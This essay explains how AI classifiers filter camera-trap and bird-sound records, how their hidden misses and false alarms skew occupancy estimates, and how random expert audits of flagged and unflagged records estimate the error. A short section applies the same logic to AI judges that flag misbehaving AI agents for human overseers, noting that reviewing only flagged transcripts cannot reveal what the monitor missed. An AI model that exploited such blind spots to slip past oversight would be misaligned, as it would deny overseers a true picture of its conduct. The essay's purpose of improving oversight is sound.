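# Keeping Independent Human Ground Truth When AI Filters What Overseers See

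## From field observation to AI-filtered records

In machine learning, ground truth is the label that people treat as correct when they check an automatic classifier. It is usually an expert's judgement, so it can be wrong. Wildlife monitoring, the repeated measurement of which animals live where and in what numbers, relies heavily on ground truth because ecologists now collect far more photographs and sound recordings than they can review, so software sorts them first. An AI filter is any AI step that decides which records a person sees, or in what form. Such a filter can save months of work, but it also determines how much evidence of its own mistakes people see.

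People who supervise AI systems face a similar difficulty. Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI systems whose output is too large or too difficult for people to check directly. In many of these methods, another AI system reads the output first. Ecologists have spent years comparing their filters with expert labels and publishing the counts, so their case is easier to follow in detail.

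### The path of one record

Ecologists used to survey badgers on foot. The Irish Times' *Ecologists are leaving the field as AI moves in* describes surveyors walking field margins at dawn, looking for setts (burrows), latrines, snagged hair and tracks, and keeping a tally on paper. They rarely had to see a badger, and they came home knowing which hedges nobody had searched. However, Besson, Alison and colleagues (2022), in *Towards the fully automated monitoring of ecological communities*, call the traditional methods labour-intensive and often invasive, and say their cost limited how large an area and how long a period ecologists could cover.

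A camera trap replaces the walk with an unattended camera, which in most designs fires when something warm moves in front of it. A badger that passes behind the camera leaves no record. Cold-blooded animals may leave none even when they pass in front, because the sensor responds to contrasts in surface temperature. *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop* (Alsini, 2026), a review of 201 camera-trap studies, describes one project that instead recorded video continuously at 27 sites. Frogs made up 28.7% of the 11,458 videos in the project's dataset. *Improving the integration of artificial intelligence* (Cowans et al., 2024) separates errors of this kind from classifier errors. The distinction matters because relabelling photographs cannot reveal an animal that the camera did not capture.

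Wind-blown grass also sets cameras off, and blank images are often 60–70% of the total, according to Ferguson in *AI cuts wildlife tracking time from months to days*. The usual tool for removing them is MegaDetector, an open-source model that detects animals, people and vehicles and gives each detection a confidence score, to which the project applies a cut-off. In *A Machine Learning Application to Camera‐Traps*, a study of interactions between plants and animals, the researchers treated any image with no detection above 0.8 as blank and checked a stratified random subset by hand. A higher cut-off loses more animals and a lower one keeps more empty images. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reannotation-Free Automatic Recognition Methods for Empty Camera Trap Images* that users struggle to balance the two.

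The surveyor saw the empty hedge as well as the tracks, whereas a person working after the detector sees only a small share of the record. In *Multi‐Species Impacts of Invasive Opuntia Cacti on Mammal Habitat Use*, the cameras took 1,726,954 images. Sorting them with MegaDetector and removing pictures of people and vehicles left 186,861, about 11%, for volunteers on the website Zooniverse. The volunteers agreed that 22,714 of these were empty, which gave a count of the detector's false alarms, but their work could not show how many animals were in the 1.5 million images they never received. An expert also labelled 26,952 images that volunteers had classified and found that the volunteers had identified at least 97.3% of the images of each focal species, but this figure also applies only to images that had already passed the filter.

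If the badger's picture is kept, a species classifier assigns it a label and a score. Google's SpeciesNet chooses among 2,498 categories. *Where wild things roam* (Birch and Morris, 2026) reports that it finds 99.4% of the images containing animals in test projects held out of its training, that it names a species 83% of the time, and that 94.5% of those names are correct. Multiplying the last two figures gives a correct species name for roughly 78% of animals; the rest get a broader category or a wrong name. A surveyor who couldn't identify a track could write "unknown", but a classifier with a fixed list may lack that option. *Is conservation AI ready?* warns that an animal missing from the list may then receive the most similar label on it.

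A score becomes a detection only when somebody sets a threshold, the score a record must reach in order to count. Sound recordings show the step well. BirdNET, the most widely used bird-sound classifier, cuts audio into three-second windows and returns species labels with scores between 0 and 1. Clapp, Tingley and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Acoustic Data as Phenological Distributions*, applied it to 18,568 hours of audio from 185 sites in Olympic National Park, in the US state of Washington. For each of 29 species an expert listened to 200 clips that BirdNET had given that species' name, and marked each one right or wrong. A logistic regression then related the probability *q* that a label is right to its score *s*:

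ln(*q* / (1 − *q*)) = *a* + *b s*

Setting *q* to 0.95 and solving gives each species its own threshold, *s*\* = (2.94 − *a*) / *b*, and the team discarded every label below its species' threshold. This is careful work by the standards of the field, but it involved under five hours of expert listening for more than two years of sound, and BirdNET had already labelled every clip the experts heard. The exercise measured false alarms, and Clapp and colleagues say they did not measure how many birds BirdNET missed. An observer standing in the forest would have heard at least some of those birds.

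The losses at each stage compound. Suppose, using invented figures, that the camera fires for 80% of passing badgers, the detector keeps 95% of those pictures, and the classifier and threshold together keep 75% of what remains. Then 57% of passes (0.80 × 0.95 × 0.75) end up as detections. An expert who relabelled every photograph could measure the last two factors but not the first.

The final step is a statistical model, which turns detections into a claim about a population. Often the claim concerns occupancy, the probability *ψ* that a species is present at a site. If a species that is present turns up in any one survey with probability *p*, then a site with *K* surveys and no detection has probability

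(1 − *ψ*) + *ψ*(1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>

The first term covers a site with no badgers, and the second covers a site where every survey missed the badgers. Repeated surveys let the model estimate *ψ* and *p* separately, so it can handle a fair number of misses. The basic model does not allow for false alarms, and Clapp and colleagues note that a single one can flip a site from unoccupied to occupied. The surveyor's paper form listed a latrine by a particular gate, but the land manager now reads a map or a trend line.

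### Counting the errors

A small table with invented counts is enough to define the error measures. Of 10,000 images, 200 contain a badger. The columns show the ground truth, and the rows show whether the classifier flagged the image. The AI filter passes flagged records on for attention and sets unflagged records aside.

| | Badger | No badger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 true positives | 80 false positives | 240 |
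| Unflagged | 40 false negatives | 9,720 true negatives | 9,760 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

A false positive is a record that the classifier flags but that doesn't contain the target, and a false negative is a record that contains the target but that the classifier doesn't flag. Precision is the share of flagged records that contain the target, here 160/240, or 67%. Recall is the share of records containing the target that the classifier flags, here 160/200, or 80%. The base rate, the share of all records that contain the target, is 2%. Accuracy is a poor guide when the base rate is this low, because a classifier that never flagged a badger would be right on 98% of the images, close to the 98.8% that this one gets right.

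Precision also changes with the base rate, even if the classifier does not. Write *π* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the share of badger-free images that the classifier flags (80/9,800, or 0.8%). Then

precision = *rπ* / (*rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*))

The same classifier's precision would drop from 67% to about 16% in a valley where badgers appear in 20 of 10,000 images. Precision measured at one site is therefore weak evidence of precision at another.

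Reviewers can check precision by opening the 240 flagged images, but to check recall they have to find the 40 missed badgers among the other 9,760 images, which nobody has a reason to open in the normal workflow.

Hitchcock, Tollington and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing the Accuracy and Efficiency of Camera Trap Image Analysis*, show that raising a classifier's threshold can affect two species differently. They tested a British mammal classifier on 234 records, including 177 of hedgehogs and eight of badgers, from a camera survey centred on household gardens. The published rates imply that at a threshold of 0.65 the classifier found six of the eight badgers and mislabelled about twelve other records as badgers. At 0.95 it still found six, with about one false alarm, so the stricter threshold reduced errors without missing more badgers, though eight records are too few to settle much. For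 hedgehogs, precision was 1.00 at every threshold, but recall fell from 0.20 to 0.12 as the threshold rose. At the strictest threshold, anyone who checked only the pictures labelled "hedgehog" would have found no mistakes, even though the classifier missed 88% of the hedgehogs. After the team retrained the model with 2,341 more labelled images, recall at that threshold rose to 0.30.

A larger dataset shows the usual tradeoff between precision and recall. Fairbairn, Burmeister and colleagues (2025), in *BirdNET can be as good as experts for acoustic bird monitoring*, compared BirdNET with two experts on 930 one-minute recordings from a Munich rooftop, counting each species as present or absent in each minute. With a threshold of 0.1, BirdNET produced 1,196 true positives, 2,267 false positives and 546 false negatives. With a threshold of 0.54 and overlapping windows, it produced 975 true positives,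 426 false positives and 767 false negatives. Precision doubled from 0.35 to 0.70, and recall fell from 0.69 to 0.56.

The same study shows that human ground truth can be incomplete. At its best setting for the whole dataset, BirdNET reported two species that were missing from the experts' list, which counted as two false positives. When the experts rechecked the audio, they found that the house martin was a mistake, but all 14 song thrush detections were correct and they had missed the species themselves.

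### How far automation has gone

In camera trapping, software commonly sorts the images before people do the final check. Of the 201 studies in Alsini's review, 75 filter out empty images. Only 37 report a system in operational use and another 33 a prototype or field trial, while 114 use only archived images. Alsini finds that automation most often reaches practice with people still in the workflow. Journal articles probably undercount everyday use, since wildlife agencies have little reason to publish theirs. Birch and Morris mention one such agency, the Idaho Department of Fish and Game, which runs SpeciesNet as a first pass before human verification.

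Researchers are now testing whether the last human check can be removed. The Applied Ecologist's *Review of camera trap images by artificial intelligence produce accurate models* (2026) summarises a study, led by Daniel Thornton of Washington State University, that ran images from Washington, Montana and Guatemala through SpeciesNet with no human review. The team fitted occupancy models to the output and compared them with models built on expert labels. Ferguson reports that the two agreed in roughly 85–90% of cases, and that processing took days instead of the usual six or seven months. One co-author helped build SpeciesNet, but the comparison was against expert labels, and the result is plausible for common species because occupancy models pool many chances to detect each one. The study covers a small subset of species, and Ferguson notes that very rare and easily confused animals remain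 a problem.

Acoustic monitoring has spread just as widely, though its classifiers are less accurate. Pérez-Granados describes in *Optimizing BirdNET* how cheap recorders and free software have carried it from a small group of scientists to land managers and the public. Newer classifiers such as *Perch 2.0* (2025) are trained on other animals as well as birds. Yet when Funosas, Sebastián-González and colleagues, in *A global assessment of BirdNET performance*, tested BirdNET on recordings that local experts had annotated at 67 sites worldwide, precision ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across continents and recall from 0.24 to 0.52. Even on the continent with the highest recall, BirdNET missed nearly half of the vocalisations. These misses matter a good deal for counting songs but less for compiling a species list, because a bird that sings all week gives BirdNET many chances to detect it.

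These outputs increasingly feed decisions. In *Artificial intelligence and decision support in applied ecology*, Ammar, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trace how data from volunteers' recorders in the British Bat Survey pass through a classifier and expert review of uncertain calls, then feed into national population trends and conservation policy. They also ask that systems that process data on the device document what they discard, because an auditor cannot re-examine a recording that was not kept. Some practitioners still check AI output in full. Andrew Speer, of the Irish ecological consultancy Scott Cawley, told The Irish Times that his team used AI to pull the relevant clips from 47 hours of bat footage and then audited the results by hand, since an ecologist may have to defend every data point in a planning dispute.

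Besson and colleagues wrote in 2022 that automation had reached only limited steps of the workflow. *CamAgent* (Deng, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to join the steps together. A user types a question about tiger activity, for example, and the model plans which analyses to run, ordinary code computes the numbers, and the model writes the answer. The system has sensible guards, including that it won't estimate occupancy if the cameras' running times are undocumented. In a test of six questions on a dataset of 1,376,017 records from a national park in north-east China, no software call failed. When asked to assess the Siberian tiger records, including possible label noise, the system checked 7,745 of them for missing fields, bad timestamps, formatting faults and duplicates, but none of these checks would catch a deer mislabelled as a tiger.

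Beery (2026), in *AI & Ecology*, describes this change from her own experience as a computer scientist at MIT whose work includes MegaDetector. Ten years ago, she writes, she built models for fixed labelling tasks, and ecologists who adopted them cut processing times from years to days. She now works on tools that help scientists explore huge databases and look for patterns nobody had asked about, a shift she calls one from "AI-assisted labeling to AI-enabled discovery". Her essay is a personal account and offers no measurements. She describes full autonomy as error-prone, argues for strategic human oversight, and wants ecologists to keep their observational skills even as fewer of them work in the field. But discovery is harder to check than labelling, because a pattern across ten million records can't be checked against a single photograph the way someone who knows badgers can check a label.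 Trust in the pattern depends on the error rates of every step that produced it.

### A similar chain in AI oversight

An overseer of AI systems is at the end of a similar chain. Suppose a company runs thousands of AI agents that write code and send messages, and one of them misbehaves. The logs may miss the event, just as a camera may fail to fire for a badger. Software then drops the log entries that look routine. An AI judge, a model that scores, flags or summarises another model's behaviour for human overseers, scores what is left, and scores past a threshold become flags. A report then gives a rate of misconduct across all the agents, and the overseer reads it along with perhaps a few flagged transcripts. Reading flagged transcripts is enough to estimate the judge's precision, but someone also has to read unflagged ones to estimate its recall.

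## How classifier errors stay hidden and change ecological results

Camera-trap researchers rarely report how many of their labels are wrong. In *A protocol for error prevention and quality control in camera trap datasets*, Silva-Rodríguez, Cortés and colleagues (2025) reviewed 147 recent articles and found that only seven (4.8%) reported any measure of quality control. Some of the other teams probably checked their labels without reporting it, and the sample covered camera-trap work in general, with or without AI. But readers of the other 140 articles can't tell whether the error rate was low or never measured. The paper's protocol starts before classification, with checks for broken cameras and storage errors, and ends with a test of whether the dataset is fit to analyse. Ammar and colleagues list validation among the areas where ecologists have adopted AI faster than oversight has developed.

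### Why nobody notices

A researcher checking the folder of leopard images can find a civet and move it, but won't see a leopard that the classifier labelled "blank". Each round of review makes the dataset look cleaner without reducing the number of missed leopards.

Whytock, Świeżewski and colleagues (2021) report an extreme case in *Robust ecological analysis of camera trap data*. They tested a classifier for Central African forest animals on 23,868 images that it had not seen in training, from 227 camera stations in Gabon, and discarded labels with less than 70% confidence. For the crested guineafowl, precision was 100% and recall was 5.3%. With so few guineafowl images, those figures work out to one correctly labelled picture out of about 19, so anyone who opened the guineafowl folder would have found that one picture and no sign of the others.

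Overall accuracy would also have hidden the problem. Red duikers, blue duikers and elephants made up about two-thirds of the images in that test, and the classifier found at least 96% of each. It found only 29% of the *Mandrillus* (mandrill and drill) images, which made up 1.8% of the total. If it had missed all of them, overall accuracy would have fallen by about half a percentage point.

Errors also cluster in particular places and conditions. In *Trade-off between deep learning for species identification and inference*, Kervellec, Fanjul and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on images from the French county of Jura and then ran it on images from the county of Ain. Recall for chamois, a mountain goat-antelope that is one of the lynx's main prey, fell from 81% to 8%. Precision fell only from 86% to 82%, so checking the pictures labelled "chamois" would have given almost no warning.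 Whytock and colleagues describe a common cause: a classifier can learn the background at a particular camera instead of the animal. They add that accuracy can shift with the season, for example after heavy snow.

Darkness causes similar problems. Infrared flashes that animals can't easily see produce black-and-white pictures, often of lower quality. In Doñana National Park in south-western Spain, Santoro, Gutiérrez-Zapata and colleagues (2025), in *Essential tools but overlooked bias*, found that the precision of two AI classifiers fell at night, mainly because more of the images labelled "empty" contained something. A filter would normally discard these mislabelled images, which are likely to show nocturnal species.

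Average recall doesn't show how a classifier's misses are distributed across sites. A classifier that misses 10% of the animals at every site can have the same average recall as one that misses every animal at a tenth of the sites, but only the second would lead an ecologist to conclude that the species is absent from those sites.

### A rare species and a good classifier

False positives are easier to see than misses, but there can be far more of them than a classifier's headline figures suggest. Specificity is the share of records without the target that the classifier leaves unflagged, or 1 − *f* in the notation of the precision formula above. A classifier with 99% specificity still flags 1% of the records without the target.

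In an invented example, cameras take 100,000 images, and a rare wild cat appears in 100 of them. A classifier with 90% recall and 99% specificity correctly flags 90 of the cat images, but it also flags 1% of the other 99,900, which is 999 images. Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged images show the cat, so precision is 8.3%, even though the classifier's overall accuracy is 99%.

Rearranging the precision formula gives the base rate *π* above which most flagged records are genuine:

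*π* > *f* / (*r* + *f*)

With these figures, the threshold is 1.1%, about eleven times the cat's base rate. To reach 90% precision for this cat, the classifier would need a specificity of about 99.99%, or about one hundredth as many false alarms as it has now.

Real classifiers behave like this. In the Gabon test, a catch-all class for birds made up about 0.1% of the images, and its precision was 11.2% even though the published figures imply a specificity of roughly 99.4%. A rare class can still have high precision. Pangolins were about as rare in the same test, but their precision was 94.1%, presumably because few other animals look like a pangolin.

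Low precision does limited damage as long as someone reviews the flags, because a person can look through 1,089 flagged images in an afternoon and discard the false ones. It matters much more when the labels go directly into a statistical model.

### How one false alarm fills an empty site

The basic occupancy model describes the animals and the survey separately. Each site *i* has a true state *z*<sub>*i*</sub>, which is 1 if the species is present and 0 if it is absent:

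*z*<sub>*i*</sub> ~ Bernoulli(*ψ*)

This means that *z*<sub>*i*</sub> equals 1 with probability *ψ*, the occupancy. Ecologists then divide the survey into periods called occasions, often several days long. The record *y*<sub>*ij*</sub> is 1 if at least one image from site *i* on occasion *j* carries the species' label, and 0 otherwise:

*y*<sub>*ij*</sub> | *z*<sub>*i*</sub> ~ Bernoulli(*z*<sub>*i*</sub> *p*)

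The survey detects the species with probability *p* on each occasion at an occupied site. The detection probability, *z*<sub>*i*</sub> *p*, is zero at an empty site, so a detection there is impossible under the model.

Take a site with five occasions and no detections, and let *ψ* be 0.3 and *p* be 0.4. The species might be present and have escaped detection five times, and the probability of that, given the blank record, is

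*ψ*(1 − *p*)<sup>5</sup> / [(1 − *ψ*) + *ψ*(1 − *p*)<sup>5</sup>] = 0.0233 / 0.7233 ≈ 3%

Now suppose the classifier mislabels one image on the third occasion. The record becomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, which has probability *ψp*(1 − *p*)<sup>4</sup>. This expression no longer has a term for an empty site, so the probability that the site is occupied rises from 3% to 100% and stays there however many blank occasions follow.

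Misses distort the model's estimates much less. If the classifier loses half of the detections evenly across sites, *p* drops from 0.4 to 0.2, and the chance that an occupied site goes undetected on all five occasions rises from 8% to 33%. The model can still estimate the lower *p* and correct *ψ* for it, with wider uncertainty, as long as the misses are spread fairly evenly or the model includes whatever causes them, but a site where the classifier misses everything looks the same in the data as an empty one.

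False alarms can make the rare cat seem much more widespread than it is. Suppose it lives at ten of the 100 sites. With a specificity of 99%, each camera produces about ten false cats, so practically every site counts as occupied. With a specificity of 99.99%, precision reaches 90% and only about ten false alarms remain across the survey. If they fall at random, they land on eight or nine of the 90 empty sites, and the share of sites with a detection nearly doubles, from 10% to about 19%. The occupancy model's estimate would probably be higher still, because sites with a single detection suggest that cameras often miss the species. If all ten false alarms came from one camera at an empty site, pointed at a stump that looks like a cat, they would add only one site. Ecologists have developed occupancy models that allow for false positives, but the basic model is still widely used.

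### Volunteers against AI in Doñana

Santoro and colleagues measured these effects on real labels. Their 35 cameras stood at random points in the national park, at least a kilometre apart. Three mammalogists provided the ground truth by sorting the 51,588 test images into seven classes. Of these images, 30,948 were empty and 13,073 showed deer, but only 439 showed rabbits or hares and 129 showed badgers. The mammalogists revised some of their "empty" labels after a detector gave a different result.

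The team compared these labels with three other sets, one from volunteers and two from AI classifiers. Volunteers on Zooniverse classified each image separately, and an image normally left the site once five of them agreed on a species or three called it empty. EfficientNet, which the team had trained largely on images from the park, classified the whole image. DeepFaune, which its developers had trained on a broader collection, finds the animal first and classifies a crop around it. EfficientNet could process in about 21 hours the images that had taken the volunteers 443 days.

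The AI classifiers produced more false detections than the volunteers, who had higher precision in every class, by day and by night. But the volunteers missed more animals. The classifiers had higher recall for four of the five animal groups at night, and both classifiers found a much larger share of the badgers.

The researchers then fitted basic occupancy models to the first 30 days of data, once for each set of labels. The table gives the median predicted occupancy across the park, with the range of the middle 95% of predictions in brackets. That range shows how much predicted occupancy varies from place to place, not how uncertain the estimate is.

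| | Experts | Volunteers | EfficientNet | DeepFaune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | 0.98 (0.92–0.98) | 0.999 (0.999–1) | 0.98 (0.92–0.98) | 0.98 (0.92–0.98) |
| Rabbits and hares | 0.237 (0.132–0.475) | 0.173 (0.112–0.562) | 0.548 (0.351–0.750) | 0.761 (0.346–0.901) |
| European badger | 0.762 (0.400–0.806) | 0.825 (0.363–0.829) | 0.540 (0.167–0.771) | 0.686 (0.657–0.729) |

For deer, the source of the labels made almost no difference. For rabbits and hares, EfficientNet's labels more than doubled the figure from expert labels, and DeepFaune's more than tripled it. A manager who relied on either classifier would have thought that the main prey of the endangered Iberian lynx was widespread in places where it is scarce. False positives would be expected to have this effect, because a species that occupies few sites is absent from many others where a wrong label can record it as present.

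The badger figures are harder to explain. Both AI classifiers gave a lower median than the experts, which false alarms alone would not produce. With 35 cameras, 129 badger images and 44 candidate models, a few changed detections can alter which model fits best, and the best-fitting model did change with the labels. DeepFaune's median of 0.686 is fairly close to the expert 0.762, but its predictions range only from 0.657 to 0.729, so its map shows almost no variation across the park. With the expert labels, estimated occupancy was about 0.4 in some parts of the park and 0.8 in others. Anyone using DeepFaune's map to decide where to protect badgers would miss these differences, and could not detect the problem from the park-wide figure.

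Santoro and colleagues ran a simulation on a grid of 10,000 cells to separate the causes. They set true occupancy to 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and used the same three values for the chance of detecting a present species at least once in five occasions. In each run they sampled 200 sites, then randomly flipped detections to non-detections and the reverse until recall and precision reached chosen values between 0.50 and 1.00. They then refitted the model to the altered data and calculated the root mean square error, a measure of the typical gap between predicted and true occupancy.

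Precision had by far the largest effect on the error. In a log-scale regression of the error on all four quantities, the coefficient per standard deviation was −0.621 for precision and −0.027 for recall. An increase of one standard deviation in precision, about 15 percentage points, therefore cuts the error by roughly 46%, while an increase of one standard deviation in recall cuts it by about 3%. When precision was low, species that were easier to detect had larger errors, because at a fixed precision, more true detections come with more false ones.

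The design of the simulation accounts for some of that gap. Random flips scatter false positives over as many empty sites as possible, which does the most damage, and spread misses evenly, which the model handles best. Real errors cluster, so a loss like that of the chamois in Ain could matter far more than the small coefficient for recall suggests. Even so, the simulation indicates that a team may make its occupancy estimates worse if it lowers its threshold to catch every animal and counts on repeated surveys to average out the mistakes.

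### When AI labels are good enough

Daniel Thornton's team found that fully automated results matched expert-based models in roughly 85–90% of cases. The AI-based models also recovered many of the relationships between where mammals live and gradients such as elevation, according to The Applied Ecologist. Misses did little harm because the observations were repeated, but repetition also gives the classifier more chances to record a false detection at an empty site, so precision for the tested species must have been fairly high as well. These results conflict with the Doñana findings less than they seem to, because the divergence that Ferguson reports from Thornton's study was in rare and hard-to-identify species, and in Doñana the AI labels worked well for deer.

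The Gabon test had similarly mixed results five years earlier. Whytock and colleagues compared occupancy predictions from AI and expert labels at the 227 stations for four species, using five-day occasions. At the strictest confidence threshold, AI labels explained 91% of the variation in the expert-based predictions for leopards and 82% for both golden cats and elephants, but less than 10% for chimpanzees. At the 70% threshold, the classifier had found 88% of the chimpanzee images, compared with 78% of the golden cat images, but chimpanzees had the lowest precision of the four species, at 83.5%. That pattern fits the Doñana simulation. Whytock and colleagues instead attribute the poor agreement to missed chimpanzees. They have some evidence for this, because agreement improved considerably when they limited the expert labels to images that passed the threshold. Missed chimpanzees and false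 identifications may both have contributed.

The effect of classifier errors also depends on the ecological question. In *Deep learning-based ecological analysis of camera trap images*, Bevan, Pantazis and colleagues trained classifiers on some of the images from 176 cameras in Kenya's Maasai Mara and 148 in and around Bardia National Park in Nepal, then used the rest to compare results from AI and expert labels. The AI labels gave species counts at each camera close to those from expert labels, even when the researchers deliberately mislabelled 10% of the training images or halved the training set. Species counts are not very sensitive to labelling errors because a species needs only one correctly labelled image in the whole survey to be counted.

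Classifier errors had more effect on results about how a single species responds to people. Expert labels showed that nilgai, large Asian antelopes, occupied more sites on unprotected land than in the Nepalese park, but none of the classifiers' labels showed this difference. In Kenya, AI labels often suggested that Grant's gazelle favoured land near human infrastructure, but the expert labels gave little evidence of this pattern. The classifiers had probably confused it with Thomson's gazelle, which looks similar, had ten times as many training images and did show the pattern.

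The oddest case is the sambar, a large deer that expert labels showed favouring the Nepalese park. This preference did not appear in the standard classifier's labels, but it did appear in those of some classifiers trained on deliberately damaged data. Bevan and colleagues concluded that this result was probably spurious, because as training got worse, the classifiers labelled more and more other species as sambar. Agreement with the experts is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, since errors can occasionally combine to produce the right answer.

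Researchers also require different levels of confidence before accepting a label. In Doñana, DeepFaune ran at its lowest permitted threshold, 25%, and EfficientNet's labels included some with confidence as low as 23%, whereas Bevan's team required 70%. A low threshold lets in more false positives, so the Doñana figures may overstate the error that a more selective user would see. In Gabon, the elephant estimates improved dramatically as the threshold rose. But Lonsinger, Dart and colleagues (2023), in *Efficacy of machine learning image classification for automated occupancy-based monitoring*, found that a 95% threshold did not reliably correct the occupancy estimates for jackrabbits, kit foxes and pronghorns. Raising the threshold can't remove mistakes that the classifier makes with high confidence, and it also discards some correct identifications.

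Lonsinger and colleagues got better results when they gave AI a smaller role. When software only removed empty images and one person labelled the rest, review effort fell by 97.7% and the occupancy estimates were reliable. A person sees every image that becomes a detection, which protects precision. The software could still miss detections by discarding images that weren't empty, but two observers had labelled the full set for comparison, so the researchers could tell that these misses did little harm in their survey.

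Longer sampling occasions also hide missed images. The classifier missed 92% of the chamois images in Ain, but Kervellec and colleagues still got similar occupancy estimates from AI and human labels. This was because they pooled detections by month, and one correctly labelled image was enough to count a month as a detection. The comparison was also less demanding because 18 of the 29 sites kept their human labels in both versions. The researchers warn that the result might not hold with weekly or daily occasions.

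Familiar surroundings help a classifier, but they don't guarantee accurate ecological results. Bevan's team trained and tested on the same cameras, and the Gabon test used cameras in forest settings much like those in the training images. EfficientNet had a similar advantage in Doñana, but its labels still more than doubled the estimated occupancy of rabbits and hares.

All of the favourable comparisons cover only species with enough expert-labelled images to test. Bevan and colleagues dropped every species with fewer than 20 expert labels in the test images, along with birds, livestock and mixed groups of lookalikes, which left 20 mammal species in Kenya and eight in Nepal. Whytock's team meant to include gorillas but had too few captures. "Most species" in these results therefore means most of the species common enough to test, but conservation decisions often concern rarer ones.

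A team also cannot judge from a classifier's ordinary test scores whether the ecological results are reliable. When Bevan's team added more and more wrong labels to the training data, the classifiers' scores got worse, but the error in the occupancy results showed no matching trend. The more direct check, which these researchers used, is to fit the same ecological model to expert labels and AI labels from the same images. Whytock and colleagues concluded that ecologists can use fully automated labels after this kind of validation, provided they keep repeating it on fresh subsamples of their own data.

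## Estimating error with an expert audit sample

Whytock and colleagues advise validating on fresh subsamples, but that advice leaves open which records the expert should label. An audit sample draws records at random from both the flagged and the unflagged, so a few hundred expert labels can correct a count of a hundred thousand records.

### Drawing the sample and correcting the total

In an invented example, a classifier flags 2,000 of 100,000 short audio windows as containing a particular bird. The aim is to estimate how many windows actually contain the bird and how far off that estimate might be.

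The analyst starts with a list of every window, including the 98,000 that the classifier set aside. This step rules out a good deal of ordinary practice. The rules come from survey statistics, and *Good practices for estimating area and assessing accuracy of land change* (Olofsson, Foody and colleagues, 2014) sets them out for people who make maps from satellite images. It requires analysts to know the inclusion probability, which is the chance that a given record enters the sample, for every record they draw. That probability must also be above zero for every record in the population. A deleted window has an inclusion probability of zero, as did the 1.5 million camera-trap images that never reached the volunteers in the *Opuntia* study.

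A random number generator then picks 200 of the flagged windows and 500 of the unflagged ones. An expert listens to all 700 in shuffled order, without knowing which were flagged, and marks whether the bird is there. Experts make mistakes too, but the arithmetic below treats their labels as correct. If some windows are too noisy to label, the analyst should report how many.

| | Windows | Sampled | With the bird | Share | Estimated total |
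|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 200 | 160 | 80% | 1,600 |
| Unflagged | 98,000 | 500 | 5 | 1% | 980 |
| Both | 100,000 | 700 | 165 | | 2,580 |

The last column is the stratified estimator. Write *N*<sub>*h*</sub> for the number of records in pile *h*, *n*<sub>*h*</sub> for the number sampled and *p*<sub>*h*</sub> for the share of the sample that contains the bird. The estimated total *T* is

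*T* = Σ *N*<sub>*h*</sub> *p*<sub>*h*</sub>

and its standard error is

SE = √( Σ *N*<sub>*h*</sub><sup>2</sup> *p*<sub>*h*</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>*h*</sub>) / (*n*<sub>*h*</sub> − 1) )

The standard error is 57 windows for the flagged pile and 437 for the unflagged pile. Their squares add, so the combined standard error is 440, and a 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from about 1,700 to 3,400 windows. The unflagged pile accounts for 98% of the variance.

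All of that uncertainty comes from the expert hearing the bird in only five windows. If the expert had heard it in six of the 500, the estimate would have been 196 higher. The symmetric interval is also a rough approximation with so few positives. An exact binomial interval for 5 in 500 runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%, which would put the total between roughly 1,900 and 3,900.

Analysts often write the same sum record by record, which also works when there are more piles or when records have individual chances of selection. Each sampled record is weighted by one divided by its inclusion probability. A flagged window had a 1 in 10 chance of selection, so it stands for 10 windows, and an unflagged one had a 1 in 196 chance, so it stands for 196. The total is then 160 × 10 + 5 × 196, or 2,580 again. An analyst who left out the weights would find the bird in 165 of the 700 sampled windows, or 24%,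 apply that share to the whole dataset, and overestimate the total at nearly 24,000 windows.

For these figures, the best split of 700 labels is about 53 flagged and 647 unflagged, rather than 200 and 500, because labels reduce error most where a pile is large and its contents are uncertain. That would cut the standard error only from 440 to 399. Halving it to 220 would take around 2,300 labels. Precision depends on the absolute number of labels, so 500 windows measure a 1% miss rate about as well in a pile of 98 million as in a pile of 98,000. *Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation Good Practices* (Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues, 2025) corrects the common belief that the sample should be a fixed percentage of the data.

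The 500 windows need to be scattered. Having the expert listen to a few whole hours would yield thousands of windows, but neighbouring windows share the same birds, weather and background noise, so each adds less new information. Olofsson and colleagues cite work on European land cover in which a 10 km by 10 km block of the map gave no more information than 25 random points.

### Checking only the flags

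An expert who checked only the 200 flagged windows would have measured a precision of 80%. Scaling up gives an estimate of 1,600 windows with the bird, with a 95% interval of about 1,490 to 1,710. This interval is roughly an eighth as wide as the audit's and ends just below where the audit's begins.

The check also moves the count in the wrong direction. The classifier's raw total was 2,000, and the audit's estimate is 2,580. Removing the false positives lowers the total to 1,600, which is further from the audit's estimate. False positives and misses partly cancel in a raw count, so correcting only one of them can make the total less accurate.

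The estimated recall from the audit is 1,600 / 2,580, or 62%, but uncertainty about the unflagged pile makes anything from about 47% to 93% plausible.

### When the expert finds no misses

If the expert had found no birds at all in the 500 unflagged windows, the formula would give that pile a standard error of zero, as if the classifier could not have missed anything. A different calculation is needed. If a share *u* of the pile contains the bird, the chance that *n* random windows all lack it is (1 − *u*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The largest *u* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one that makes this chance 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the solution:

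*u* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation, which doctors call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications, and said it was valid for more than 30 patients.

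If the expert checks 500 unflagged windows and finds no misses, the upper bound on misses is 0.6% of the unflagged pile, or 588 windows. Recall could therefore still be as low as 73%.

For rare species the bound is very loose. The wild cat in the earlier example appears in 100 of 100,000 images, and the classifier misses ten of them. A random sample of 500 unflagged images would contain none of the ten about 95% of the time, and the rule of three would then allow for up to 593 missed cat images. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that the rule can also overstate the frequency of an unobserved side effect in drug safety, where regulators expect companies to use it. The bound is still correct, because it is only an upper limit. But a team that wants to find the ten missed images will need to supplement the random audit with targeted review, in which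 experts look at the records most likely to be informative.

### How land-cover mappers estimate area

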